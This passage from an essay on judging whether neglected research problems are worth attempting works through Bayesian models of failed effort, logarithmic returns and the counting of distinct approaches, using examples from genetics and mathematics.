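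Researchers also drop neglected genes after finding them. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, these studies identified 18,295 genes whose activity changed, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, most of them already well studied. The 18,295 genes include nearly every human gene, so being on the list is little evidence that a gene is important. But the list does show that the neglected genes were in the data when the researchers chose which ones to write about.

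Fear of having less impact would be a poor reason to avoid less-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers about these genes have typically received more citations than papers about popular ones. The comparison leaves out failed projects that never produced a paper, so it does not prove that neglected genes are a better choice. Isserlin and colleagues say that getting a paper on an unfamiliar protein into a top journal takes much more work, so the ones that appear may be unusually good. Working on little-studied genes may also carry a real career risk, as Rocha and colleagues cite evidence that junior scientists who do so are less likely to go on to run a laboratory.

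### Hamming's argument

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave a reason to leave some problems alone in a 1986 talk called "You and Your Research". He told scientists to work on important problems. As Newport summarises it in *You and Your Research*, Hamming considered a problem important only if it had a clear impact and the scientist had a "reasonable attack" on it. His examples of problems that fail this test were time travel, teleportation and antigravity. He thought most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack one of them.

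Hamming's definition combines importance with tractability. Under it, a problem isn't neglected if people avoid it because they have no way to begin. People who choose between charitable causes often take the opposing view that a neglected problem is an opportunity, since the first people to work on it can do whatever is easy.

The example from the first section gives some support to the opposing view. In that example, half of all problems were easy, and another year on a problem with A's record had a 3.7% chance of success. If experts had avoided A, so that the odds of its being easy started at 1 to 3 instead of even, that chance would drop to about 1.7%, still some 165 times the chance for B. If experts were much better judges and avoided only 1% of the easy problems they saw, A's advantage would shrink to a factor of about 11. A neglected problem can therefore be a better bet than a heavily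 worked one even when experts avoided it for good reason, although 1.7% may still be too low to justify a year's work.

The gene studies suggest that Hamming's test is a good guide for an individual researcher but a poor one for a whole field. Biologists who studied the receptors that had probes were following his advice, since a probe provides a reasonable attack. But if everyone waits for a probe before taking an interest in a receptor, nobody has a reason to make one.

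Some problems are neglected even though researchers have a way to attack them. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of human genes had never been the subject of a paper of their own, and that for 83% of those, existing data could help someone plan an experiment. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and turned up often in large experiments. Nobody followed it up until shortly before their study, when experiments on the gene itself showed that it helps to stabilise the junctions between cells in the body's linings. The best opportunities are probably neglected problems like this one, where somebody can already describe a first step.

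### Questions for specialists

Publication counts can show that a problem received little effort, but specialists are more likely to know why. It helps to ask several of them separately, because people in the same field often repeat one another's opinions. If ten of them heard the same warning from one supervisor, their answers amount to one opinion. Someone who has left the field may be more candid about what it rewards.

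1. **Had you heard of this problem before today?** If most people who work nearby had not, obscurity is the likely cause.
2. **Have you tried it, or do you know anyone who has? How long did they spend, and what stopped them?** The answers also improve the estimate of effort. "We ran out of money" and "every method gives the same useless bound" have very different implications.
3. **If you had a free year, what would you do first?** This is Hamming's test. A specialist who can describe a plausible first step but has never taken it probably has some reason other than difficulty.
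4. **What tool, dataset or result would make you start work on it, and has anyone tried to produce it?** If several people name the same thing and nobody has tried to make it, the tool may be the better project.
5. **Would you give it to a doctoral student?** If not, ask whether the student would be likely to fail, or would succeed and get little credit for it.
6. **When did you last think seriously about whether it could be solved?** Someone who decided twenty years ago that a problem was hopeless was judging it by the methods of that time.

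## Calculating what failed effort says about difficulty

Estimating the chance of success from past failure requires a model of how effort solves problems. Three models are simple enough to work by hand. They differ in what they treat as unknown: whether the problem has a solution, how fast work solves it, or how much total work it needs. In all three, E is the effort already spent without success and d is the additional effort available, both in researcher-years. In the examples, problem A has E = 5, problem B has E = 5,000, and both have d = 50.

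The models count every researcher-year as a separate attempt. Attempts that failed for a shared reason provide less information than an equal number of independent failures. The next section discusses this complication.

### A known solution rate

In the simplest model, the only doubt is whether the problem has a solution. Let p be the prior probability that it does, and let r be the solution rate if it does, constant and known in advance. Over a small slice of effort, the chance of failure is 1 minus r times the size of the slice. Multiplying these chances over all the slices in E gives exp(-rE), the chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after effort E. (Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.) A problem without a solution is certain to remain unsolved, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that the problem is solvable, p', as

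p' = p·exp(-rE) / (p·exp(-rE) + 1 - p)

The numerator is the probability that the problem is solvable but still unsolved after the effort so far, and the denominator is the probability that it is still unsolved, whether or not it is solvable. The chance of solving it in the next d researcher-years is p' × (1 - exp(-rd)).

Suppose a problem has a 90% chance of being solvable and, if it is solvable, a 1 in 10 chance of being solved per researcher-year. Five researcher-years of failure lower the probability that it is solvable to 85%, and 50 lower it to 6%. After 5,000, the probability is effectively zero. But that last result depends on the assumed rate. If the rate is 1 in 5,000, the same 5,000 researcher-years lower the probability only to 77%.

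At the lower rate, another 50 researcher-years have a 0.9% chance of solving A and a 0.8% chance of solving B. A's neglect gives it almost no advantage here, because someone who already knows the rate learns nothing about it from failure.

Davidson used the same kind of update in his AI forecasts. In one exercise he started with a 20% prior probability that human-level AI is impossible. The failure to build it by 2020 raised that probability to 23% when he measured effort in calendar years and put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 300. When he measured effort by computing power, which had grown very fast, the probability rose to 50%. Failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when a solvable problem would more likely have been solved by now.

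### An unknown solution rate

People usually want to find out the rate, r. The gamma model assumes that the problem is solvable and puts a prior on r proportional to r^(a-1)·exp(-br). The shape, a, controls how concentrated the prior is, and the scale, b (which statisticians often call the inverse scale), is an amount of effort in researcher-years. The average rate is a/b. With a = 1 and b = 10, the average is 0.1 per researcher-year, though much lower rates are also plausible, and half of such problems would be solved within the first 10 researcher-years.

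Updating on failure multiplies the prior by exp(-rE), the chance of that failure at each rate r. The result is proportional to r^(a-1)·exp(-(b+E)r), which is the same distribution with b + E in place of b. *The Pareto-Gamma Mixture* (McNulty, 2021) gives actuaries the general rule that every waiting time adds its length to b and every wait that ended adds 1 to a. An open problem is a wait that has not ended, so E is added to b and a does not change.

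The chance of failing for another d researcher-years is the average of exp(-rd) over this updated distribution. Adding up r^(a-1)·exp(-cr) over all positive values of r gives a total proportional to 1/c^a. Dividing the total for c = b + E + d by the total for c = b + E gives ((b+E)/(b+E+d))^a, so the chance of success is

1 - ((b+E)/(b+E+d))^a

Lun and Khattree (2021) credit a 1968 paper by Harris with this way of mixing exponential waiting times to get a Lomax, or Pareto type II, distribution.

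With a = 1 and b = 10, the chance that 50 more researcher-years solve A is 1 - 15/65, or 77%. For B it is 1 - 5,010/5,060, or 1%. Raising b to 100 cuts A's chance to 32% but leaves B's at 1%, because 100 researcher-years add little to 5,000. With b back at 10, lowering a to 0.5 cuts A's chance to 52% and halves B's.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The gamma model includes a much older rule as a special case. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, gave every chance between 0 and 1 the same prior probability, and got (N+1)/(N+2). By the same reasoning, the chance of success on the next trial after n straight failures is 1/(n+2). This equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the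 real trials.

The chance of failing m more times is (n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1), which simplifies to (n+1)/(n+1+m). The gamma model gives the same result when a = 1 and b is the length of one trial.

The rule's weakness is that its results depend on the length chosen for a trial. With a trial of one researcher-year, the rule gives every problem a 50% chance of being solved in the first researcher-year of work. Davidson found that in 1956 the rule would have given AI researchers a 91% chance of matching human abilities within ten years with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Even after 64 years of failure, it gave a 20% chance of success by 2036, five times his own central estimate in calendar years. He avoided the problem by choosing the chance of early success directly, based on the record of other ambitious research goals. Choosing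 b in researcher-years avoids it here too.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, correct the rule in another way. For a problem with no successes so far, their version amounts to setting b to zero, so the chance of success is d/(E+d). That gives an even chance of a solution by the time the effort has doubled, which is the Lindy rule applied to effort. Davidson warns that this reasoning predicts success too soon when little effort has been spent. Applied to a month-old building, it would predict that the building will last about another month, though most buildings last far longer. Similarly, people often have good reason to think a problem is hard before anyone has tried it.

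### A log-uniform prior on difficulty

The log-uniform model puts the prior on difficulty itself, giving equal probability to each doubling up to some maximum M. The probability that the difficulty lies between two values is then proportional to the natural logarithm (ln) of their ratio. Failure rules out every value below E and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest alone, so the remaining range runs from E to M. The next d researcher-years solve the problem if its difficulty lies between E and E + d, which has a probability of

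ln((E+d)/E) / ln(M/E)

The formula does not depend on the bottom of the original range, as long as it was below E. With M = 1,000,000, A's chance is ln(11)/ln(200,000), or 20%, and B's is ln(1.01)/ln(200), or about 0.2%.

This model also assumes that a solution exists. Suppose instead that there is a 10% prior probability that the problem has no solution, and that the range starts at 1 researcher-year. After 5,000 researcher-years of failure, that probability rises to 22%, which lowers B's chance from 0.19% to 0.15%. Long failure raises the probability that no solution exists slowly when the prior already allowed for very hard problems.

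### Which conclusions depend on the prior

The table shows the chance of solving each problem with another 50 researcher-years of work under different assumptions. The known-rate row includes the 10% prior chance that no solution exists.

| Model | A | B | A's chance divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 1 in 5,000 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 10 | 77% | 1.0% | 78 |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 1,000 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 6 |
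| Gamma, a = 1, b = 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| Log-uniform, M = 10,000 | 32% | 1.4% | 22 |
| Log-uniform, M = 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.19% | 105 |

A is the better bet in every row. Its advantage is roughly a hundredfold under both the gamma prior with b = 10 and the log-uniform prior with M = 1,000,000. But A's chance of being solved is 77% under the first prior and 20% under the second, so a funder who needs to know whether A will probably be solved gets opposite answers.

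A's advantage is stable because the chance of a solution per researcher-year depends on past effort, E, in a similar way in both models. The chance is about a/(b+E) in the gamma model and 1/(E·ln(M/E)) in the log-uniform model. Once E is large compared with b, both are roughly inversely proportional to E, and B's E is a thousand times A's. The advantage is less than a thousandfold partly because 50 researcher-years is ten times all the effort A has received, so the last of those years add much less to the chance of a solution than the first.

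A's chance varies more because five researcher-years of failure are too few to outweigh the prior. B's record is long enough to mostly determine its chance, at least until M comes close to E.

Neglect stops mattering in the rows with a large b. Someone who was sure from the start that a problem would take something like 10,000 researcher-years learns little from the failure of 5 researcher-years of work, or even 5,000. A neglected problem is a much better bet only if there was a real chance that it was easy, so people's reasons for avoiding it belong in the prior.

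A person who cannot decide between two priors can average them, but should also update the weight on each. Suppose they start with equal weight on the gamma prior with b = 10 and a log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000,000. A's five researcher-years of failure lower the weight on the gamma prior to 43%, and A's averaged chance is 44%. B's failures lower the weight on the gamma prior to 0.5%, because under that prior a problem had only a 1 in 500 chance of lasting so long. B's averaged chance is 0.2%.

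Davidson shows that keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. For example, a person might think a button is equally likely to be dead or to have a 50% chance of making a sound at each press. If they never change those weights, they will put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, and so the chance of at least one sound in three presses at about 58%, even though they think there is only a 50% chance that the button works at all.

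### The argument for the log-uniform prior

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the Global Priorities Project essay that models difficulty as a threshold, argues for the log-uniform prior. His argument covers problems that need solving only once and have no obvious group of similar tasks for comparison. It doesn't cover giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that is easy to estimate. It also doesn't cover proofreading a long book, because the time needed is easy to estimate.

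Cotton-Barratt first considers a person who knows nothing about a problem. Their prior should not favour any scale of effort, so it must follow a power law. After some failure, it becomes a Pareto distribution, and the chance of success from the next unit of effort is a constant divided by the effort so far. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had already proposed a Pareto distribution for forecasting progress in AI, in a paper announced in MIRI's *Predicting AGI*. But Cotton-Barratt finds the constant hard to choose. The distribution also implies that the problem is certainly solvable and that a solution could arrive at any minute, which people often have reason to doubt.

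He therefore asks what prior would be reasonable for someone who knows a little about a problem's difficulty but not its order of magnitude. His rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% probability. A prior that passes must be spread widely on a logarithmic scale. It is also likely to be smooth, because vague uncertainty blurs any sharp features. It will probably have a single peak too, unless the person has distinct ideas about how a solution might come. Such a curve is never very far from flat over its middle range, so a flat line can approximate it there. In the example he draws, the two rarely differ by much more than a factor of 2 over that range. A log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years gives each tenfold range a 17% probability, well below his 30% limit.

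The approximation makes each doubling of total effort equally likely to bring a solution, as judged before the work begins. Cotton-Barratt also finds the end of the range easier to guess than the constant in a Pareto distribution. He doesn't claim the prior is exactly right. It can't be flat everywhere, since the probabilities would add up to more than 1. It is also inaccurate when somebody knows a limit on the difficulty. If a project includes a routine part that costs 1,000 units, its total difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow but certain method would cost 100,000, there is a large chance that the difficulty is exactly 100,000.

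### Logarithmic returns in whole fields

A prior is a belief, so the pattern it predicts may not appear in practice. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that it does appear, at least roughly, across a field with many different problems, where each doubling of the field's total resources should produce about the same benefit.

Cotton-Barratt derives this by assuming that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, and ten problems take about 1 unit of effort each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, the groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 units in total. Each successive group brings the same benefit for ten times the effort.

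The result is similar if nobody can tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with effort divided equally among those still unsolved. The field had solved 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. If returns were exactly logarithmic, another unit of effort would be half as useful at 2,000 as at 1,000. In the model, its usefulness fell only by a factor of 1.4, because effort was going to fewer and fewer problems. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects the discrepancy matters little in practice, since real fields tend to find new questions as they answer old ones.

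Cotton-Barratt draws his evidence from several areas. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, as they would under logarithmic returns. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut a product's cost by a fixed percentage, which is consistent with logarithmic returns if workers learn in proportion to what they make and their improvements multiply. As a comparison from outside research, Cotton-Barratt adds that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

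These cases are better evidence for the pattern than for the explanation. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that it is unclear whether drug approvals stayed flat only because companies had already found the easy drugs. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of leading contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but faster, with the square root of the total, in young ones. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives other curves from other distributions of opportunities. It cites a 2021 model of charitable spending in which doubling the budget lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall by half.

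None of this evidence measures how difficult any single problem was before people solved it. A direct test would need data on how much effort each of many comparable problems took. Records of how long conjectures took to prove come closest to such data, and they belong with the base rates discussed later.

### How much tractability can vary

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, a hundredfold error about a problem's difficulty can change the estimated value of working on it by only a factor of two. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) applies the formula to fusion with illustrative inputs. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Since others would probably solve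 the problem eventually, the main benefit of an extra dollar is to bring the solution forward. He estimates that benefit as 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln(100)), or about $22 for each dollar spent. If success needed 10,000 times the present total instead of 100 times, the estimate would still be about $11, because difficulty enters the formula through a logarithm.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) generalizes this. Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it, or the chance of solving it if it is all or nothing. His baseline is 10% per doubling. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that intractable. He expects that 1,000 times the resources would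 raise the chance well above 10% even for starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, and he thinks important problems like that are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling.

A and B both fit inside this range. Under the log-uniform prior with M = 1,000,000, the next doubling of effort has a 6% chance of solving A and a 13% chance of solving B. B's chance is higher because its failures have ruled out more of the prior's range. But a doubling takes 5 researcher-years for A and 5,000 for B, so a single researcher-year is far more likely to solve A. Kwa's claim is therefore compatible with very large differences in what one more researcher-year can achieve.

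Kwa himself lists exceptions. Returns may not be logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, takes about the same effort per tonne from start to finish. A problem may also be impossible, or nobody may know how to approach it, as with Hamming's example of teleportation.

Readers who replied to Kwa's essay discussed these exceptions further. One pointed out that logarithmic returns are a prior for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet it was obvious that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Another argued that the logarithmic pattern fails at very low levels of effort, because extreme neglect can signal a hidden obstacle and because a neglected field may have no way to use money. That reader had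 looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund.

A third exchange concerned a school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. Kwa thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. The reply was that a student who has tried every method they know, and can't learn new ones, might reasonably put it lower. Kwa conceded that his estimate could fall below 1% for some kinds of problem, especially when the solver can't learn anything new.

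The disagreement is easier to see in Cotton-Barratt's version of the formula, which multiplies a logarithmic term, the probability that the problem is solvable within the assumed range, and a correction for whether a solution is plausible at the present level of effort. The logarithmic term rarely changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten, and Kwa's argument limits only that term. The probability can be close to zero, as for a perpetual motion machine, and so can the correction, as for sending people to other stars soon. B would fall below 1% per doubling only if the probability that it has a solution were less than about 8%. That is hard to believe for a well-posed conjecture, but it may be realistic for a request for a particular object or method.

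Kwa's range therefore works best as a check. Someone who claims that one problem is 1,000 times less tractable than another per doubling should be able to say what they know about the harder problem's structure, or why they think it is impossible.

### Why a single best guess misleads

Under the threshold model, replacing the whole distribution with one number makes every plan a certain success or a certain failure. If the best guess for B's difficulty is 5,040 researcher-years, then 50 more will solve it, but if the guess is 5,060, they will achieve nothing. The log-uniform prior gives a 0.2% chance of success in both cases.

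It is unclear which single number best estimates the difficulty. After A's five failed researcher-years, the log-uniform prior with M = 1,000,000 gives a median difficulty of about 2,200 researcher-years and a mean of about 82,000, but the most likely value is just above 5. A funder who relied on the median or the mean would reject a 50-year programme as hopeless, although it has a 20% chance of success. In the gamma model with a = 1, the same programme has a 77% chance of success, yet the mean difficulty is infinite because very low success rates are possible and add enormous amounts of effort to the average.

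A best guess can also make a contribution look more important than it is. Suppose other people will spend 500 researcher-years on A whatever happens, and someone proposes to add 50. The extra work decides whether anyone solves A only if the difficulty lies between 505 and 555. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability of that is 0.8%, compared with 20% if nobody else were working on A. A planner whose best guess was 530 would conclude that the extra 50 would decide whether A was solved. The 0.8% doesn't include the benefit of solving A sooner, which extra work done early could bring if A turns out to be easier.

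### Adjusting for partial progress

These calculations all use only the fact that the work so far has not solved the problem. Researchers usually know more. Suppose the people working on B showed that it follows from two separate statements, spent 4,000 researcher-years proving one of them, and have spent 1,000 on the other without success. Only the last 1,000 count as failed effort on the remaining statement. In the gamma model with a = 1 and b = 10, and with the same prior for the remaining statement as for a whole problem, another 50 researcher-years have a 4.7% chance of success, compared with 1% if all 5,000 are counted as failed effort.

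This could easily be too optimistic. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of the difficulty, so progress on the other parts hardly helps. People also tend to finish the easy parts first, so the prior for the remaining part should usually be more pessimistic than the prior for the whole problem.

If both statements are still unproved, success is much less likely. Suppose each has already received 2,500 researcher-years of work and will receive 25 more. The chance of proving each one is about 1%, and the chance of proving both is about 0.01%. Davidson gives a similar example using Laplace's rule. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 is 20% if one part is missing, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. These figures assume that the parts are independent, so that solving one doesn't change the chance of solving the others. If a single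 new idea could settle several of them, the true chance is higher.

Often nobody knows how many parts remain. Davidson modelled this case too, holding the chance of success over the first 100 years fixed. When a goal has several parts, the yearly chance of success starts very low, because there has been no time to finish them all, then rises and slowly declines. After about 35 years, it was within a factor of 2 of the yearly chance in a one-part model. The simple formulas are therefore more likely to overestimate the chance of solving a problem that has received little work, like A, than one that has received a great deal.

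If specialists are sure that A needs at least 20 more researcher-years, the calculation should rule out every difficulty below 25. The chance that a 50-year programme succeeds then falls from 77% to 46% in the gamma model, and from 20% to 7% in the log-uniform one. Davidson found that ruling out success before 2025 lowered his combined estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

When progress follows a steady, measurable trend, as transistor counts per chip did for decades, Davidson recommends extrapolating the trend instead of using models like these. Mathematicians can sometimes do something similar when they improve a numerical bound step by step towards a conjectured value. But the last step may need a new method, so a bound that is 90% of the way there does not mean 90% of the work is done.

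## Counting distinct approaches and allowing for new tools

The models so far give too much weight to B's 5,000 researcher-years if all of that work went into one idea, because every year may have failed for the same reason. An estimate of tractability should therefore count approaches as well as years, where an approach is a line of attack that can fail without the others failing.

### Bad approach or hard problem

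Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models somebody who has to find approaches before trying them. The solver starts with none and can think of a new one at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with probability v, independently of the others, and the solver cannot see which ones are valid. Only effort on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a constant rate that is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, so failure could be due to an invalid approach or a hard problem.

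If the solver knew the difficulty, the best policy would be to work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it and never go back. As work on an approach fails, the chance that it is valid falls, following the same formula as for a problem that may have no solution. Since the approaches are independent, work on a later one can't raise the chance that an earlier one is valid.

Wu proves that this changes when the difficulty is unknown. Failure on a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Even a valid approach takes a long time on a hard problem, so the first approach's failure is now weaker evidence against that approach. The best policy is to work on the first approach up to a limit, work on the second up to the same limit, and then divide effort between the two for a while before starting a third. The limit rises with each new approach. In one of Wu's examples,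 the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach, 1.06 on the second and 0.13 on both together, and then starts the third.

This model assumes that all approaches look equally promising at first. Wu points out that if they don't, the solver should begin with the most promising. The solver may then return to approaches already tried, even when the difficulty is known, because the untried ones are worse.

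### The likelihood of failure

The model also shows how to update on a record of failure. An approach is flawed with probability 1 - v, in which case it is certain to fail. It is valid with probability v, in which case the chance that it is still unsuccessful after a given effort is exp(-rate·effort). The chance of failure on one approach is the sum of the two:

1 - v + v·exp(-rate·effort)

For a given difficulty, the approaches succeed or fail independently, so the chance that they all fail is the product of this expression over every approach. Calculating the product with the easy rate and then with the hard rate gives the two likelihoods used in Bayes' rule.

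Suppose the probability v that an approach is valid is 0.2, and valid approaches succeed at a rate of 1 per researcher-year on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Ten researcher-years on a single approach fail with probability 0.8 + 0.2·exp(-10), or 80%, if the problem is easy, and 0.8 + 0.2·exp(-1), or 87%, if it is hard. This failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 0.87/(0.87 + 0.80), or 52%.

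If the same ten researcher-years are split evenly among ten approaches, each approach fails with probability 0.874 on an easy problem and 0.981 on a hard one. Raising these to the tenth power gives the probability that all ten fail, which is 26% for an easy problem and 83% for a hard one. If all ten do fail, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 76%.

| Failed work so far | Probability that the problem is hard | Chance that one more year succeeds on a new approach | Chance that one more year succeeds on an old approach |
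|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.3% | – |
| 10 years on one approach | 52% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 year on each of 10 approaches | 76% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 10 years on each of 10 approaches | 71% | 5.1% | 0.6% |

Ten years without success on one approach are only weak evidence that the problem is hard, because the approach was probably flawed anyway, and a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard. They are much stronger evidence against the approach, and an eleventh year on it would have only a 0.4% chance of success. A year on a new approach is almost as promising as it was at the start.

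More work on the same approaches can even make the problem look easier. With a single approach, the probability that the problem is hard peaks at 54% after about three years and is back to 50% after 1,000 years. Wu explains that somebody who keeps working on a fixed set of approaches eventually becomes convinced that they are all flawed, and then has no reason to blame the problem's difficulty. That is why the last row of the table has a lower probability than the row above it, despite ten times the effort.

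The same figures show why returning to an old approach can make sense. Three years of failure lower the chance that an approach is valid from 20% to 9%. If ten other approaches then fail for a year each, the chance that the first is valid rises to 13%, because it may just have been slow.

In these examples "hard" means that valid approaches are slow, but Wu extends the model to problems that are hard because few approaches are valid. Suppose 20% of approaches are valid if the problem is easy and 2% if it is hard, and that people work on each approach until they are sure it is flawed. Exhausting one approach raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 55%, and exhausting ten raises it to 88%. The number of approaches tried matters under both definitions, but long work on each one adds little evidence only when "hard" means that valid approaches are slow.

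### What counts as a separate approach

Papers with different titles may use the same approach, and finding out where each attempt stopped helps show whether they do. If twenty papers all fail because they need a better version of the same inequality, they are closer to one approach than to twenty, because if one had succeeded, the other nineteen probably would have too.

Specialists will disagree about the count, so it should be a range, like the estimate of effort. If the ten approaches in the example were really only three, with the ten years divided equally among them, the probability that the problem is hard would be 61% instead of 76%.

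### Dead ends that nobody reports

Researchers often repeat one another's failures without knowing it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms competing on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. Each can switch to a safer but less valuable line. A firm that discovers a dead end switches without telling its rival, because it doesn't want competition on the safer line, so the rival carries on with research that the first firm knows is useless.

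Akcigit and Liu estimate the wasted effort by simulating two firms, using figures based on the drug industry, with five out of six risky lines of research being dead ends. Together the firms spend an average of 14.9 years of risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 if they share what they find, so about a quarter of the recorded effort is wasted. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for an open problem, but the share could be much higher when more than two groups work in isolation.

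In the model, silence can also discourage people. The weaker firm gives up after 36 months without a result, partly because it expects that a successful rival would have announced its result. Hearing nothing therefore suggests that the rival found a dead end, but sometimes the rival has found neither a result nor a dead end, and the line is good. When several groups abandon a problem, some may only be reacting to the others, in which case their departures are not independent evidence that the problem is hard.

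Mathematicians have less money at stake than drug companies, but some also keep their work secret. Akcigit and Liu contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on a problem openly on his blog. Twenty-seven people wrote more than 800 comments and solved a generalisation of the problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu say the work went quickly because nobody had to repeat a failed idea. That is plausible, though we can't tell from one success how long the same people would have taken separately.

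Suppose ten people each spend a year on the same approach, and all stop at the same obstacle. They have used ten researcher-years but explored the approach only about as far as one person would in a year. With the figures from the worked example, the approach still has a 14% chance of being valid. Someone who treated this as ten years of progressively deeper work would put the chance at 4% and might wrongly dismiss the approach. The repeats should count for something, since the tenth person might have noticed something the other nine missed, but for much less than the first attempt.

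Duplicated attempts make a problem look more thoroughly explored than it is, while unpublished attempts make it look less explored. These errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so it is better to correct for each separately.

### Effort that predates a new tool

A new tool can open approaches that nobody could have tried before, so earlier failures are not evidence against them. The tool may be a theorem, an instrument or a machine. For example, mathematicians used computers to prove the four colour theorem, and an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture.

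Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known example in mathematics. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and mathematicians tried to prove it for the next three and a half centuries. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample would produce an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) that could not exist if the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was true. That conjecture, from the 1950s and 1960s, says that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers corresponds to a modular form, a type of highly symmetric function. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing from Frey's argument, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986.

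After that, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for a large enough class of curves would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles started working on such a proof, mostly in secret. He announced one in June 1993, reviewers found a gap, and he closed it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The final stage therefore took about eight or nine researcher-years, though it relied on decades of work by others on different questions.

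Ribet's theorem reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which almost all mathematicians also thought was beyond existing methods. The 350 years of failure to prove Fermat's theorem would have badly misled someone estimating its tractability in 1987, because nearly all of that failure came from other approaches. It would have been more sensible to set that record aside and estimate the effort spent on the conjecture, which by most accounts few people had tried to prove directly.

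Wiles's repair also resembles the policy in Wu's model. He had tried Iwasawa theory and dropped it for a newer method. When that method failed, he saw that the reason it failed was what he needed to make Iwasawa theory work.

### Discounting old effort

It is rarely this clear that a new tool applies. One way to handle the doubt is to estimate the probability that the tool makes the old record irrelevant, and to update that estimate as people use the tool.

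Suppose that all of B's 5,000 researcher-years came before a certain tool existed, and that the tool has a 20% chance of transforming the problem. If it does, B is like a new problem, and the gamma model applies with a = 1, b = 10 and no past effort. Another 50 researcher-years then have an 83% chance of success. If the tool doesn't transform the problem, the 5,000 years count in full and the chance is 1%. The weighted average is 17%, compared with 1% before the tool arrived.

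Now suppose people spend 20 researcher-years using the tool and fail. If the tool had transformed the problem, they would have had a two-in-three chance of succeeding by then, so the probability that it transformed the problem falls from 20% to 8%. The chance that the next 50 researcher-years succeed falls to about 6%. After 100 researcher-years of failure with the tool, these probabilities are about 2% and 1.7%. A new tool is therefore a good reason to reconsider an old problem, but that reason weakens quickly if competent people try the tool and fail.

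A quicker method is to count each old researcher-year as a fraction of a new one. If B's old years count for a tenth each, its effective effort is 500 researcher-years and the next 50 have a 9% chance of success. This is reasonable when the tool improves existing approaches instead of adding new ones. But the fraction is a guess that strongly affects the answer, so it is worth trying several.

### The sensitivity conjecture

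The sensitivity conjecture in theoretical computer science was open for about 30 years before Hao Huang proved it in 2019 using mathematics that had been available the whole time.

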